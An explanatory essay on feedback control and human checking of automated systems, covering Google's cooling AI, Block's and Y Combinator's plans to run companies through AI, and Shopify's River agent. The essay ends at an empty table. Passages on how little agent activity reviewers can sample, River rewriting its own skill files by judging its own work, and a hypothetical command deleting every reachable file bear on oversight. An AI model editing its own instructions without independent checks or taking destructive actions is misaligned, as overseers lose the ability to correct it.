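# Open-loop and closed-loop automation, and human checking after the fact

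## Open loops, closed loops and when people check

A closed-loop automated system measures its results, compares them with a goal and adjusts what it does next. An open-loop system acts without using measurements of its results to correct itself. The terms come from control engineering. A boiler on a thermostat is closed-loop, while a boiler on a timer is open-loop because it burns for the same two hours on a mild morning as in a hard frost. The textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* distinguishes the two by whether the controller uses a measurement of the thing it controls.

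Engineers now also apply the terms "open-loop" and "closed-loop" to software and to AI agents, which are AI models that carry out a task in many steps by using tools such as a command line or a database. Diana Hu of the start-up investor Y Combinator applies them to entire companies. A person may have to agree before such a system carries out an action (prior approval), or may inspect its actions and results afterwards (after-the-fact checking). After-the-fact checking does not delay the work, but whether it corrects the work depends on how late it happens, how much of the work it covers and what people do about the findings.

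### A heater and a draught

Suppose a heater gives out exactly enough heat to keep a room at 20 degrees in still air. Someone opens a window, and the draught cools the room by 5 degrees. In an open loop, the heater's output doesn't change, so the room stays at 15.

Now add a thermometer and a rule: for every degree the room falls short of 20, the heater adds enough heat to warm it by *k* degrees. Call the shortfall *e*. The draught contributes 5 degrees to it and the correction removes *k* × *e*, so

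*e* = 5 − *k* × *e*, which gives *e* = 5 / (1 + *k*).

With *k* = 4 the shortfall is 1 degree, so the room sits at 19. With *k* = 9 it is half a degree. The shortfall never reaches zero under this rule, because the correction would then switch off and the room would cool again. Still, the rule removes most of the error without anyone measuring the draught or even knowing about the window. The textbook chapter derives an expression of the same form for a car's cruise control. A 1% slope slows the car by 5 miles an hour with the throttle fixed, but by only 5/101, or about a twentieth of a mile an hour, with feedback at a combined strength of 100.

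A very large *k* looks attractive until the measurement comes late. Let the reading arrive one step behind, so that each correction responds to the previous shortfall:

*e*(next) = 5 − *k* × *e*.

At *k* = 4 the room starts 5 degrees too cold. The heater adds 20 degrees' worth of extra heat, which brings the room to 35 and makes the next shortfall −15. The next two shortfalls are 65 and −255. In the equation the error grows without bound, but a real heater would reach its limits long before this and swing between full power and off. At *k* = 0.5 the shortfall goes from 5 to 2.5, 3.75 and 3.125, and settles near 3.3.

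The formula 5 / (1 + *k*) still gives the resting point in both cases, but delay determines whether the room reaches it. Each step multiplies the distance from the resting point by −*k*, so the swings die away only if *k* is below 1, which keeps the shortfall above 2.5 degrees. Late feedback therefore has to be gentler, which leaves more of the error in place.

A recorded lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare shows the same effect in a small robot that has to stop at a chosen distance from a wall. The robot's corrections add up from one step to the next, so unlike the heater it can reach its target exactly. With an instant sensor, the best setting brings it to the right spot in a single step. If the sensor is one step late, the same setting drives the robot into the wall, then back, then forward again, repeating every six steps. The best setting with this delay is a quarter as strong, and the robot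 takes longer to arrive.

### Recording, measuring and control

A closed loop needs a record, measurement and control. If a thermometer prints a room's temperature on a roll of paper, the printout is a record. Comparing the reading with a target of 20 degrees measures whether the result was right, and turning up the heat is control. An organisation can easily have a record without the other two. Computers make recording simple, so many organisations have a searchable record (a stored stream of actions and decisions that people or machines can query later) but nobody who compares its contents with any target.

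Measurement can also fail. The textbook chapter describes a thermostat beside a roaring fire in the living room while someone freezes in the study. It also retells a story about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a thermometer reading below 300 degrees. The supervisor found him keeping the reading down by holding the thermometer under the cold tap, and they got out just before the explosion.

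The best-known breakdown of the loop for software is IBM's from 2003, which gave a self-correcting computer system four functions: monitor, analyse, plan and execute, with a shared store of knowledge between them. *How to Design a Closed-Loop Data Platform From First Principles*, an essay written in response to Hu, argues that companies are good at monitoring but have almost nothing in the store that states what *should* happen. Without such policies, software can detect that a figure has changed but can't judge whether the change is acceptable. The essay also recommends recording every action and the reason for it in the store, so that the next round of monitoring can take them into account. This seems to be the right list of parts, but the essay assumes that closing the loop is a good idea. The heater at *k* = 4 had every part in place and still went wrong because its reading was one step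 late.

Checking after the fact closes the loop only if the findings change what the system does next. Suppose an auditor reviews last month's actions and finds that the system overcharged a customer. If nobody acts on the auditor's report, the system makes the same mistake next month and the loop stays open. Refunding the customer repairs that one result but leaves the cause in place. Correcting the price list closes the loop, because the system then charges the next customer differently. The loop still counts as closed if a person makes the correction by hand, as a driver does when adjusting speed after looking at the speedometer.

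### Before, during and after the action

The standard way to describe how much say a person keeps in an automated system comes from underwater robotics. In the 1970s divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and nobody could build a robot that could work alone on the seabed, so engineers looked at ways to divide the job between a computer and a distant operator. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, proposed a ten-level scale of automation. According to the later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not, and they never meant the scale as a design guide.

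Sheridan (2014), in *Automation as alien*, restated it in nine levels. The right-hand column below adds the point at which a person can check.

| Level | What the computer does | When a person can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The person does everything |
| 2–4 | Suggests options, ranks them, or recommends one | Before: the person chooses and acts |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | Before ("in the loop") |
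| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | During ("on the loop") |
| 7 | Acts, and always informs the person | After ("out of the loop") |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | After, if the person asks |
| 9 | Acts and ignores the person | Not at all |

The phrases in quotation marks became common much later. The newsletter essay *Human In The Loop Required. Or was that On the Loop?* traces "on the loop" to a US Air Force planning document on drones from May 2009, and the three-way split to a Human Rights Watch campaign against autonomous weapons three years later. It finds the distinction between "in" and "on" in levels 5 and 6 of the 1978 scale. The Air Force wanted to use fewer pilots. If one pilot could supervise several aircraft, fifty standing patrols would need 150 pilots instead of 570.

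One step on the scale can matter a great deal. The Patriot air-defence missile has one mode in which an operator must approve each launch and another in which the operator may veto it. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan report in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* that crews typically left it in the second mode in March and April 2003. During that time, Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and an American F-16 pilot, warned of a hostile radar, fired on what turned out to be a Patriot battery. Operators had about 15 seconds to veto a launch, which was too short to sort out the false targets that nearby batteries produced on one another's screens or to confirm by other means that an aircraft was friendly. The veto mode was nominally level 6, but with too little time to use the veto, it was hard to tell apart from level 7.

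Haldar, a blogger on AI agents, calls the phrase "human in the loop" a cop-out because it doesn't specify whether the person is approving the final result, the steps the agent took, its interpretation of the goal or the evidence it relied on.

### What delay and sampling cost

A system that performs 600 actions an hour, day and night, and gets 1 in 1,000 of them wrong makes 0.6 errors an hour. If errors are repaired as soon as they are noticed, the number uncorrected at any time is, on average, that rate multiplied by the detection delay, the time between a wrong action and the moment someone or something notices it. Cutting the delay from a week (168 hours) to an hour therefore reduces the number of uncorrected errors from about 101 to 0.6. To get the same improvement with a week's delay, the engineers would have to cut the error rate to 1 in 168,000.

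This sum holds only if people can repair an error once they find it. When they can't, as with a launched missile or a deleted file with no copy, finding the error sooner can only prevent the next one, so the check has to come before the action takes effect. At one minute per action, approving 600 actions an hour keeps ten people busy around the clock, and people who approve one harmless action after another tend to stop reading them.

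So most organisations check a sample afterwards. Suppose a reviewer reads 2% of the actions and spots 80% of the errors among those. The chance of catching any single error is 0.02 × 0.8, or 1.6%. Over a week, the reviewer reads 2,016 of the 100,800 actions, which takes about 34 hours at a minute each. On average, those actions contain two of the week's 101 errors, and the reviewer spots 1.6 of them.

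A reviewer is more likely to notice a fault that recurs. If the same fault occurs 100 times, the chance of missing every instance is 0.984^100, or about 20%, so the reviewer has about an 80% chance of noticing it at least once. The chance reaches 50% at 43 repetitions. These figures are generous because they treat each reading as an independent chance to recognise the fault, and a reviewer who does not recognise a certain kind of fault the first time probably won't recognise it the fifth time either. If the 80% recognition rate means that reviewers can recognise four kinds of fault in five and never recognise the fifth, the chance after 100 repetitions falls to about 69%, and further repetition cannot raise it above 80%.

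Sampling is therefore a poor way to catch individual errors but a fairly good way to learn what kinds of error a system makes. It is more useful when the record is searchable, because a reviewer who finds one instance of an error can then search for the other 99.

### Google's data-centre cooling

Google closed the loop on its data-centre cooling in stages. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind introduced a system that recommended cooling settings to data-centre operators. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) reports the result. Google measured the 40% saving by running a live data centre with the recommendations switched on and then off, according to ACHR News' *Machine Learning Reduces Google Data Center Cooling Bill* (2016). The saving equalled 15% of the site's energy overhead, which also includes electrical losses and other inefficiencies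 outside cooling.

At this stage people closed the loop by vetting the advice and carrying it out themselves, roughly level 4 on Sheridan's scale. They learned from the advice, for example, that spreading the load over more cooling equipment worked better than concentrating it on less. But they told DeepMind that this took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could get the savings without it.

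*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a new system that took readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes. It predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and chose the best one within its safety constraints. It then sent those settings to the plant, which applied them without waiting for a person.

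Eight mechanisms limited what could go wrong. The software discarded any action in which its confidence was low. It checked the rest against constraints that the operators had written, and the local control system then checked them against its own constraints. Other software monitored continuously for violations and kept the cloud system and the plant in constant contact. If there was a violation, it moved the plant to a neutral state without a sudden jolt. Conventional rules were available as a backup, and an operator could take over at any time. Google also confined the system to a narrower range of settings than it might have used, even though this meant smaller savings.

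Those savings rose from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later. This doesn't show that direct control did worse than advice, which saved 40%, because the two figures were measured differently. The 2016 number came from an on-off test at a live site. The 2018 number is an average measured against performance before AI control, which is a weaker comparison because other things may also have changed. Both numbers are Google's own. The 2018 results do support the claim that the company could take people out of the routine cycle and keep a substantial saving. Gamble and Gao expected to widen the limits as the technology matured and to try the method in other industries. *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control* (Lu, Ryu and colleagues, 2018) reported that a learning agent could safely regulate temperature and airflow on a Google server floor after just a few hours.

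Cooling suits closed-loop automation because sensors report temperature and energy use within minutes, the system can reverse a poor setting in its next five-minute cycle, and engineers can write the safety limits as numbers. Emailing customers is less suitable because no sensor can measure whether an email was the right one to send.

### What automation leaves to people

Google's operators could still take over, but a year of not running the plant may have affected how well they could do so. Bainbridge examined this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short, influential paper about process plants and cockpits. She observed that designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate everything they can and leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These are mostly watching the system and stepping in when it fails.

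Stepping in takes skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-judged actions, while a novice overshoots and sets it swinging around the target, as the heater did with its late thermometer. Bainbridge pointed out that the refinements of "gain and timing" go first, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may come back to the controls as a novice. The operator also has to step in when something unusual has gone wrong, which makes the task harder. Operators of manual plants would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone answering an alarm doesn't have that time.

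Watching an automated system is no easier. Laboratory studies found that even highly motivated people cannot sustain visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Managers tried to enforce attention by making operators keep a log, but found that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. It is also unclear what the operator should compare those numbers with, since the company installed the computer because it makes these decisions better than a person does. Google's cooling system surprised its operators when it began using winter weather to produce colder water than normal. This was a good idea, but an operator seeing it for the first time would have had trouble telling it from a fault.

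A closed loop can also hide a growing problem by compensating for it. If the draught in the heated room slowly strengthens, the heater works harder and the thermometer barely moves. The first clear sign of trouble comes when the heater reaches its maximum output, by which time the window is wide open. Bainbridge called this camouflage, and concluded that automatic systems should monitor their own corrections for unusual changes and should "fail obviously".

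Later evidence supports part of the argument. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* found in an experiment that people recovered worse from a breakdown when the automation had been carrying out the task for them. But automating the choice between options lowered their workload and improved their grasp of the situation, so the harm depends on which part of the job is automated. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that safety engineers tend to treat the variability of human performance as a defect to train or design away, even though few of their own solutions would work without people who adapt.

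Bainbridge proposed practical remedies: alarms so that operators don't have to watch constantly, automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap, a period of hands-on control in each shift, and simulators where hands-on control isn't possible. These remedies cost money. Operators get almost no practice in a plant that rarely needs them, so she suggested that the most successful automated systems, where training seems least necessary, may need the greatest investment in it.

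## Y Combinator's and Block's plans to run a company as a closed loop

Google's cooling system had thousands of sensors and a goal that engineers could write as a number. Most of a company's work, such as sales calls and hiring decisions, has neither. In spring 2026, Diana Hu of Y Combinator and Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, each proposed to get around this by having staff leave a written or recorded trace of almost everything they do and having an AI system read all of it.

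### Hu's queryable company

Hu set out the idea in Y Combinator's April 2026 talk *How To Build A Company With AI From The Ground Up*. Hu argues that companies used to run as open loops, making decisions and carrying them out but often never measuring the outcomes systematically. To close the loop, Hu says, a company has to become "queryable". Every important action should produce an artifact, such as a ticket, message or transcript, that a central AI system can learn from. Hu advises founders to record meetings with an AI note-taker, keep direct messages and emails to a minimum, put agents in the company's communication channels and build dashboards for everything from revenue to hiring.

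Hu's main example is sprint planning. A sprint is a fixed period, often two weeks, in which a software team completes a planned batch of work. The example works like this:

1. An agent gets access to the team's tickets, its Slack channels, its code on GitHub, its planning documents, customer feedback, and recordings of sales calls and daily team meetings.
2. From these it works out what the team actually shipped in the last sprint.
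3. It assesses how well that work met customers' needs.
4. It proposes a plan for the next sprint.

Engineering managers would no longer write status summaries for the people above them. Hu thinks a queryable company needs "almost no human middleware", meaning managers and coordinators whose job is to pass information along.

Y Combinator also publishes lists of products it wants founders to build. UrbanGeekz's *Y Combinator Reveals 15 Startup Ideas It Wants Founders to Build* (2026) summarises Hu's request for summer 2026, an "AI operating system for companies". Hu wants a product that connects Slack, GitHub, call recordings and other sources, because companies currently have to build these connections themselves. On the same list, Tom Blomfield asks for a "company brain" that shows agents how a company handles refunds, pricing exceptions and incidents. Blomfield's request is closer to the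 missing store of policies discussed earlier. Hu's is mostly about collecting observations, such as refund emails, which don't establish which refunds the company should have given.

### Dorsey and Botha's company without middle managers

Hu calls Block a great example. Dorsey had described Block's plan in an essay with Roelof Botha, a partner at the venture investor Sequoia who sits on Block's board. *Jack Dorsey and Roelof Botha think AI can make middle management obsolete* (Munis, 2026) dates the essay to 31 March.

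Dorsey and Botha's *From Hierarchy to Intelligence* starts with the Roman army. Eight soldiers shared a tent and a leader, ten such groups made a century of eighty, and further layers built up to a legion of about 5,000. Dorsey and Botha argue that large organisations need layers because one person can manage only three to eight others, and that every layer slows the information passing through it. If software can carry that information, companies can remove the layers.

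The software would maintain two "world models". The company model continuously tracks what Block's people are building, what is holding them up and where resources are going. Block's staff work remotely, so most of the information it needs already exists as messages, documents and code. The customer model uses transactions to describe each shopper and merchant. Block often sees both sides of a payment, because shoppers use its Cash App and shops use its Square terminals.

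An "intelligence layer" then combines Block's basic services, such as lending and card payments, into an offer for a particular customer. For example, if a restaurant is heading into a seasonal dip similar to earlier ones in the model's data, the system puts together a short-term loan, adjusts the repayment schedule and offers the loan before the owner looks for one. If the system can't put together an offer because Block lacks a service the customer needs, that failure goes on the list of things to build. Dorsey and Botha want this list to replace the roadmap that product managers draw up from their own guesses.

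People work "on the edge" of the system. They deal with what it can't perceive, such as trust or the mood in a room, and make the decisions it shouldn't make alone. Individual contributors build and run things. Directly responsible individuals own a problem, such as merchants leaving Square in one market segment, for perhaps 90 days, and can pull in people from several teams. Player-coaches train others while still writing code or designing products.

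In Sequoia's *Jack Dorsey*, a podcast interview with both men, Dorsey said that at most about five levels separated him from any employee. He wanted to cut that to two or three within the year, and ideally to have all 6,000 employees report directly to him. With fewer levels, the software would have to take over more of the managers' work. If every manager had the same number of direct reports, five levels below Dorsey would mean five or six reports each, which is within the Roman range. Three levels would mean about 18 each, and two levels about 77. With one level, spending twenty minutes a year with each employee would take Dorsey 2,000 hours, a full working year.

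The interviewer, HubSpot co-founder Brian Halligan, suggested that AI would make most of the decisions in such a company. Botha and Dorsey both disagreed. Botha said management would set the objective and people at the edge would correct and steer, while Dorsey saw the AI as supplying context for decisions.

### What Block has done since

Block's largest cut came before the essay, on 26 February 2026, when Dorsey announced that the company would shrink from more than 10,000 employees to fewer than 6,000. He told Halligan that his team had gone from exploring the idea to carrying it out in under three weeks. They estimated the fewest people who could keep the service running, then the fewest who could satisfy regulators, then the number they needed to grow and rebuild the company. They added a buffer for mistakes, and did make some. Dorsey made this decision, the biggest of the reorganisation,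 before he had the system that is supposed to inform such decisions. He expects them to be easier in future because more of the company will be legible.

A February report in Fortune (2026) says that one of the people laid off had joined Block only weeks earlier to build AI. But AI isn't the only explanation for the cuts. eWeek's *More Tech Layoffs* reports that Dorsey admitted Block had over-hired during the pandemic because of the split between Square and Cash App.

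Block reported the first results in May, in a shareholder letter filed as its *Form 8-K* (2026). By mid-April, the number of changes to live code per engineer was over 2.5 times what it had been in January. Block doesn't say how many engineers it had, but the number probably fell over that period. If engineering shrank by 40%, like the company as a whole, total code changes rose by about half (2.5 × 0.6 = 1.5).

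The letter also reports that the rate of incidents after a code change was over 70% lower in the first quarter of 2026 than a year before. Most of that quarter preceded the cuts, so they can't explain much of the fall, although Block says the rate kept improving afterwards. The letter credits AI investments and a broader effort on reliability. Both figures could also be affected by engineers or agents splitting the same work into smaller changes, which would raise the number of changes and lower the incidents per change.

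Much of this work runs through Builderbot, an AI system that checks proposed changes against a wider view of Block's code. In early April it was also making 15% of live code changes almost by itself. A person decided only whether to release them, which is prior approval, level 5 on Sheridan's scale. By June, AI was helping to write nearly all of Block's code changes, according to Pulse 2.0.

In July Block released Buzz, an open-source workspace that AI agents join as members. PYMNTS's *Dorsey’s Block Turns AI Agents Into Real Employees* (2026) reports that Buzz logs every action under the agent's own identity. (Shopify's agent River goes further in one respect, because it works only in public channels.) *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services* (Adams, 2026) reports that about two weeks later Dorsey was recommending the approach to other businesses, on the grounds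 that Block now ships products faster with nearly half its staff gone. In October Block's finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, suggested that agents could start to appear on organisation charts (Rogelberg, 2026, *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending*).

Block cut more jobs on 4 November but hasn't disclosed how many. Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, relaying a Business Insider report, lists cuts in customer operations, risk operations, and learning and content operations. In February Dorsey had defended a single deep cut by arguing that repeated rounds destroy morale, focus and trust. The staff notice described better tools for routine tasks, leaving people to concentrate on complex work, which fits the essay. But customer and risk teams presumably handle a payments company's complaints and suspicious payments, so these cuts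 fell partly on the edge.

Block's gross profit has kept growing, rising 24% year on year in the last quarter before the February cut, 27% in the first quarter of 2026 and 22% in the third. Keeping up that pace with about 40% fewer people is an achievement. AI may have taken over much of the work, or Block may have employed too many people to begin with. Block has published nothing that would distinguish between these explanations.

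### Which parts are loops

The parts of the two plans differ a good deal in how much of a closed loop (record, measurement and correction) they contain.

| Part of the plan | Record | Measured against | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu's sprint planning | Tickets, code, calls, feedback | Customers' needs, as the agent judges them | A new plan, if the team accepts it |
| Block's company model | Messages, documents, code | No stated target | Whatever people do after asking it questions |
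| Buzz | Every agent action | Nothing | None by itself |
| Failed requests | What customers asked for | Whether Block could supply it | A new service, if people decide to build it |
| The restaurant loan | Transactions | The restaurant's cash flow | A loan, and possibly better loans later |

Sprint planning had all three parts of a closed loop before the agent was added. A team that meets every fortnight to discuss what went wrong, and then changes its plan, is already running a closed loop. Hu's "open loop" companies are mostly closed loops with long delays and large gaps in what they measure. The agent can shorten the delay and make the record more complete.

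The agent cannot shorten some delays. It can detect within minutes that the team has shipped a fix, but suppose customers take four weeks to stop complaining about the fault, which is two two-week sprints or four one-week sprints. If the agent responds in full to each week's complaints, it will schedule more work on a problem the team has already solved, and will do so more often when the sprints are shorter. The heater with the late thermometer has the same problem. To avoid this, someone has to design the agent to look up in the complete record when the fix went out and discount complaints about the older version.

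The comparison with customers' needs is the weakest part of the example. An AI model decides what customers wanted and whether they got it, whereas a thermometer measures temperature independently of the heater. In a later entry in Y Combinator's *Requests for Startups* for winter 2027, Hu acknowledges a similar difficulty in training specialised AI models for fields such as energy or biology, where the hard part is finding good measures of success that can be verified.

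Block's company model is mainly a useful searchable record. Employees can ask it what is holding up a project without going through three managers. It can't yet compare two plans for the company by predicting their results, whereas Google's cooling software predicted what each possible setting would do before choosing one. Dorsey told Halligan that getting the company and customer models to predict in this way is still "very much a research bet".

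The list of failed requests works better as a loop. If customers ask for something Block can't supply, people at Block decide whether to build it, and if they do, those requests then succeed. But the list includes only failures the system recognises. Nothing is added if the restaurant gets its loan and would have been better off without it, or if a merchant gives up on Square without making a request.

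Dorsey and Botha also describe a different kind of feedback loop, in which a richer signal improves the customer model, a better model brings in more transactions, and more transactions enrich the signal. Engineers call this positive feedback because each round amplifies the last. A thermostat uses negative feedback, which pushes the temperature back towards a target. Positive feedback may be very good for Block's growth, but it doesn't correct errors, and if the model is wrong about some group of customers, the cycle can amplify the mistake.

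Block could build a correcting loop for its customers. In the interview, Dorsey describes the aim of never letting a customer's balance reach zero. That target is as clear as a thermostat's 20 degrees, and Block can read the balance at any moment for people who use Cash App as their bank account. The results in its shareholder letter, however, are about use of Moneybot, Cash App's AI assistant. Customers who take an action Moneybot recommends are five times as likely to come back to it. Those customers may have been keener from the start, and a return visit doesn't show that their finances improved.

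### How much more work gets done

Hu says that teams which work this way have halved their sprint time and got "close to 10x more done in that time". Weekly output rose about twentyfold if "that time" means the shortened sprint, or about tenfold if it means the original period. Hu doesn't name the teams, give any data or say what they counted, and works for an investor that would like founders to build such companies. Halving the sprint isn't evidence of higher output, because a team chooses how long its sprints are.

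Other interested parties report much smaller gains. *The Claude Code guide for startups*, from Anthropic, which sells the tool, draws on interviews with more than a dozen fast-growing companies and advertises engineering productivity two to three times higher. Block's 2.5-fold rise in code changes per engineer is in the same range. These companies had adopted AI agents that write code, and the agents would probably have produced much of the gain without any recording of meetings. To find out what the central system adds, a company would have to give two groups of teams the same coding agents and connect only one group to the full record.

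The best independent evidence about such firms is *AI-Native Firms*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD. It compares startups built around AI with other startups of the same industry and age, using Y Combinator's intakes from 2020 to 2024 and other US venture-backed firms from the same years. The AI-native firms are 25% smaller and their hierarchies are half a seniority level flatter, yet investors value them about the same. Managers and entry-level workers each make up a roughly 15% smaller share of their staff.

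This supports Hu and Dorsey on the direction of change but not on its size. Equal value with a quarter fewer people is a third more value per person (1 / 0.75 = 1.33), and valuations reflect investors' expectations as well as what the staff produce. If managers made up 20% of an ordinary startup, they would make up about 17% of an AI-native one, so most of the "human middleware" remains. The paper also traces much of the difference to AI inside the product the firm sells, beyond any AI tools added to its existing work. It covers how firms are structured but not whether they measure their results and correct course. Its sample ends in 2024, before the current agents, so a new sample might well show larger differences.

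Older companies may gain less, at least at first. Fortune (2026), reporting on Block's February cuts, cites a survey of 6,000 executives in four countries that found AI had not yet had a major effect on their firms' operations. This is consistent with Hu's prediction in the talk that established companies will struggle to rebuild processes that already work.

### Objections to a central system

A closed loop steers a company towards whatever it measures, and people quickly learn what that is. Estrada (2026), in *Why Block’s COO is tracking ‘gross profit per employee’*, reports that Block expects AI to help double its gross profit per employee to $2 million. Block's May forecast implies gross profit of about $10.4 billion in 2025, or roughly $1 million for each of 10,000 employees. Dividing the same profit among 6,000 people gives $1.7 million, so the dismissals alone take the measure more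 than two-thirds of the way to its target, even if nobody works any better. Hu's advice to maximise the use of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, has the same weakness, because an agent can use many tokens by repeatedly retrying a task it cannot complete.

The usual remedy is to track several measures chosen so that improving one tends to worsen another. Botha suggests combining growth, gross profit per employee and customer satisfaction. This helps as long as no single trick improves all of them. For example, splitting code changes into smaller pieces would improve both engineering figures in Block's letter without improving the work itself.

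A much older objection comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that central planners could never gather the knowledge an economy depends on, because so much of it concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling half-empty steamers. Prices let people respond to such knowledge without anyone gathering it centrally. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economise without knowing whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal.

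Botha doesn't mention Hayek, but he argues that Block's design resembles a market. He cites Adam Smith and says that customers' choices, rather than the executive who "pounds the table harder", will determine what Block builds. The plan also centralises information more than decisions, and Hayek's main concern was that the person on the spot should be able to decide. Software can also now read a note about a half-empty ship within seconds of someone writing it.

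But the shipper has to write the note, and an employee gains little by writing down something useful and may lose some influence. Traders reveal what they know by buying and selling, since they profit from acting on it. Management also still sets the company's objective, whereas no one sets one for a market. Payments are a less complete signal than Dorsey and Botha suggest when they call money "the most honest signal in the world". A loan repayment looks the same in the data whether the borrower made it easily or skipped meals to make it.

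Some knowledge never becomes an artifact. A Google Meet executive, writing in Fortune (2026), points out that formal records rarely show how a leader weighed a trade-off, who deferred to whom or how a group overcame an objection. The executive proposes capturing meetings, which would recover some of this knowledge, but a transcript would still omit what everyone in the room already knew and why someone kept quiet. Dorsey and Botha accept that the model can't sense such things and rely on people at the edge to supply them, so a company that dismisses the wrong people would lose that knowledge.

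Hierarchies may settle disputes as well as carry information. Suppose two directly responsible individuals want the same lending engineers next month. Both can consult the same company model and still disagree, and in an ordinary company a shared boss would decide. Halligan abolished organisation charts and titles at HubSpot for about nine months, then brought them back after staff objected. He thinks HubSpot lacked an intelligent system with all the signals, much as Dorsey and Botha say of flat structures at Zappos and Valve. If Block gets down to two or three levels and stays there, that will be good evidence for their view.

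Recording everything also creates legal risks. US federal law allows a recording if one participant consents, but California and several other states require everyone's consent for confidential conversations, and a remote company's calls often cross state lines. The Key Executives reports that Otter, which sells meeting transcription, faces a class action accusing it of recording private conversations without consent. In a US lawsuit, the other side can also demand relevant records, so a careless remark that would otherwise have been forgotten may be used in court.

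The venture investor a16z recommends that executives have their AI sit in on meetings they can't attend and flag what matters. It presents this as a benefit, because withdrawing a bad product costs far more than releasing it, but employees in those meetings may see it as surveillance, a fear that UC Today also raises. Otter lets users restrict access to sensitive meetings, and a company can ask for consent and delete recordings after a set time. But each protection also removes something from the record, and the meetings people most want to keep private are often about disputes, mistakes and bad news.

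## Shopify's AI agent that works only in public channels

Shopify, whose software runs online shops, has an AI agent called River that employees can use only in public channels on Slack, the company's chat system, where other staff can see the exchange. Employees mention River in a channel as they would a colleague, and it can read and write code, run tests, query company data and inspect records from live systems. It doesn't accept direct messages, and anyone who sends one gets a polite suggestion to open a public channel instead.

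In *Learning on the Shop floor*, Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke (2026), compares working with River in public channels to a *Lehrwerkstatt*, a German teaching workshop. He learned to program as an apprentice by watching experienced colleagues, and wants staff to learn to use AI in the same way. More than 100 people follow his River channel, where they comment on his requests and help with reviews. Creating the record also takes no extra effort, because an employee's request to River is the first entry, whereas Hayek's shipper would have to write a note about the half-empty steamer.

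### One session from request to merge

Shopify's engineers Javier Moreno and Burke Libbey describe a typical session in *Under the River* (28 May 2026). Suppose a support engineer finds that a discount code fails for some shoppers. A session might then go like this:

1. The engineer mentions River in the checkout team's channel and describes the fault.
2. River reads the relevant code, searches the logs and posts partial findings in the thread. The failures began after a change to how prices are rounded.
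3. A second employee, who has followed a link to the thread, warns that the fix must not alter tax calculations.
4. River continues the same session with this constraint, edits the code and runs the tests.
5. It opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to shared code.
6. An employee reviews the pull request and merges it, making the change part of the codebase.
7. The thread stays searchable, so the next person with a similar fault can start from it.

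The median session lasts 19 minutes and includes 50 tool calls (such as reading a file or running a command), or roughly one every 23 seconds. The second employee can correct the work before there is a pull request to review, but only if they are looking at the right thread during those few minutes. River can read, search and test without prior approval, but the merge requires it, unlike at the StrongDM and OpenAI teams that ship code without human review.

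### The event log and the agent loop

River runs on an internal platform called Aquifer, which separates three components. The session is a searchable event log to which the system only adds entries, in order. The harness is the program that runs the agent's loop. It reads the log, gets the next step from the AI model and passes it on. The sandbox is a disposable computing environment where the commands run.

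If the machine fails after the thirtieth tool call, Aquifer starts a new harness, possibly on another machine, which reads the log and continues the work. If the model issues a command that deletes every file it can reach, the command destroys the sandbox but not the harness or the log. Shopify can also replace the model without rebuilding the sandbox. Engineers can see every decision in one place because all decisions pass through the harness.

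This design protects the agent and its history, but it doesn't protect Shopify's customers from a faulty change that a reviewer has merged. Working in public channels also doesn't guarantee that anyone reads the sessions. Shopify counted 59,918 of them in 30 days. Reading each one for five minutes would take about 5,000 hours, or a month of full-time work for about 30 people. Reviewers, software and colleagues who happen to see a thread therefore have to do most of the checking.

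Aquifer runs other agents, including one that reviews pull requests. Moreno and Libbey say that automated sessions of this kind often involve no person, and that the log is optional for short batch jobs.

### Turning failures into instructions

When River gets stuck, employees can write down the information it lacked, either in a "skill", a file of instructions that the agent loads when needed, or in notes kept beside the code. Twelve other teams reused one employee's skill about the checkout data warehouse. Shopify also searches the transcripts for patterns and uses these to change River's skills, prompts and default settings.

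In a September 2026 podcast interview, Farnam Street's *Tobi Lütke*, Lütke described a further step. At night or during other quiet hours, River reviews the day's conversations, looks for mistakes it made after using a skill and revises the file. The AI industry calls this "dreaming". The process produces only text and does not change the model. Shopify adds the text to later sessions depending on who is asking and in which channel.

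Sometimes the remedy is a better tool. River was spending up to 30 minutes at the end of many tasks working out which tests to run. Shopify trained a machine-learning model to predict which tests a change requires, and gave River a single command that runs them. Lütke says that tasks that are unexpectedly hard for River are usually hard for people too.

River is a closed loop because a failure in one session changes what the system does in the next, which is not yet true of Block's company model. The same mechanism can spread mistakes. If the checkout skill file defines a refund wrongly, every team that uses it will get wrong figures. The nightly review is also a weak measurement, because the agent judges its own work. A reviewer who rejects a pull request provides a more independent signal.

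Most of this would also work if employees talked to River privately, since Shopify could mine those transcripts and update the same files. Public channels also let colleagues step in and copy one another's methods. In Lütke's example, a support engineer watched a colleague get River to find the right log query and did the same the next day. Willison (2026), a programmer who commented on Lütke's post, was reminded of the image generator Midjourney, whose users at first had to write their prompts in public chat channels. Willison believes this contributed to Midjourney's early success because prompting it was so finicky.

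Other companies can now buy something similar. In August, Slack launched a product that puts coding agents from several suppliers into shared channels, according to Nuñez (2026) in *Slack wants to drag AI coding out of the terminal*.

### How much Shopify uses River

| Date | Use | Code |
|---|---|---|
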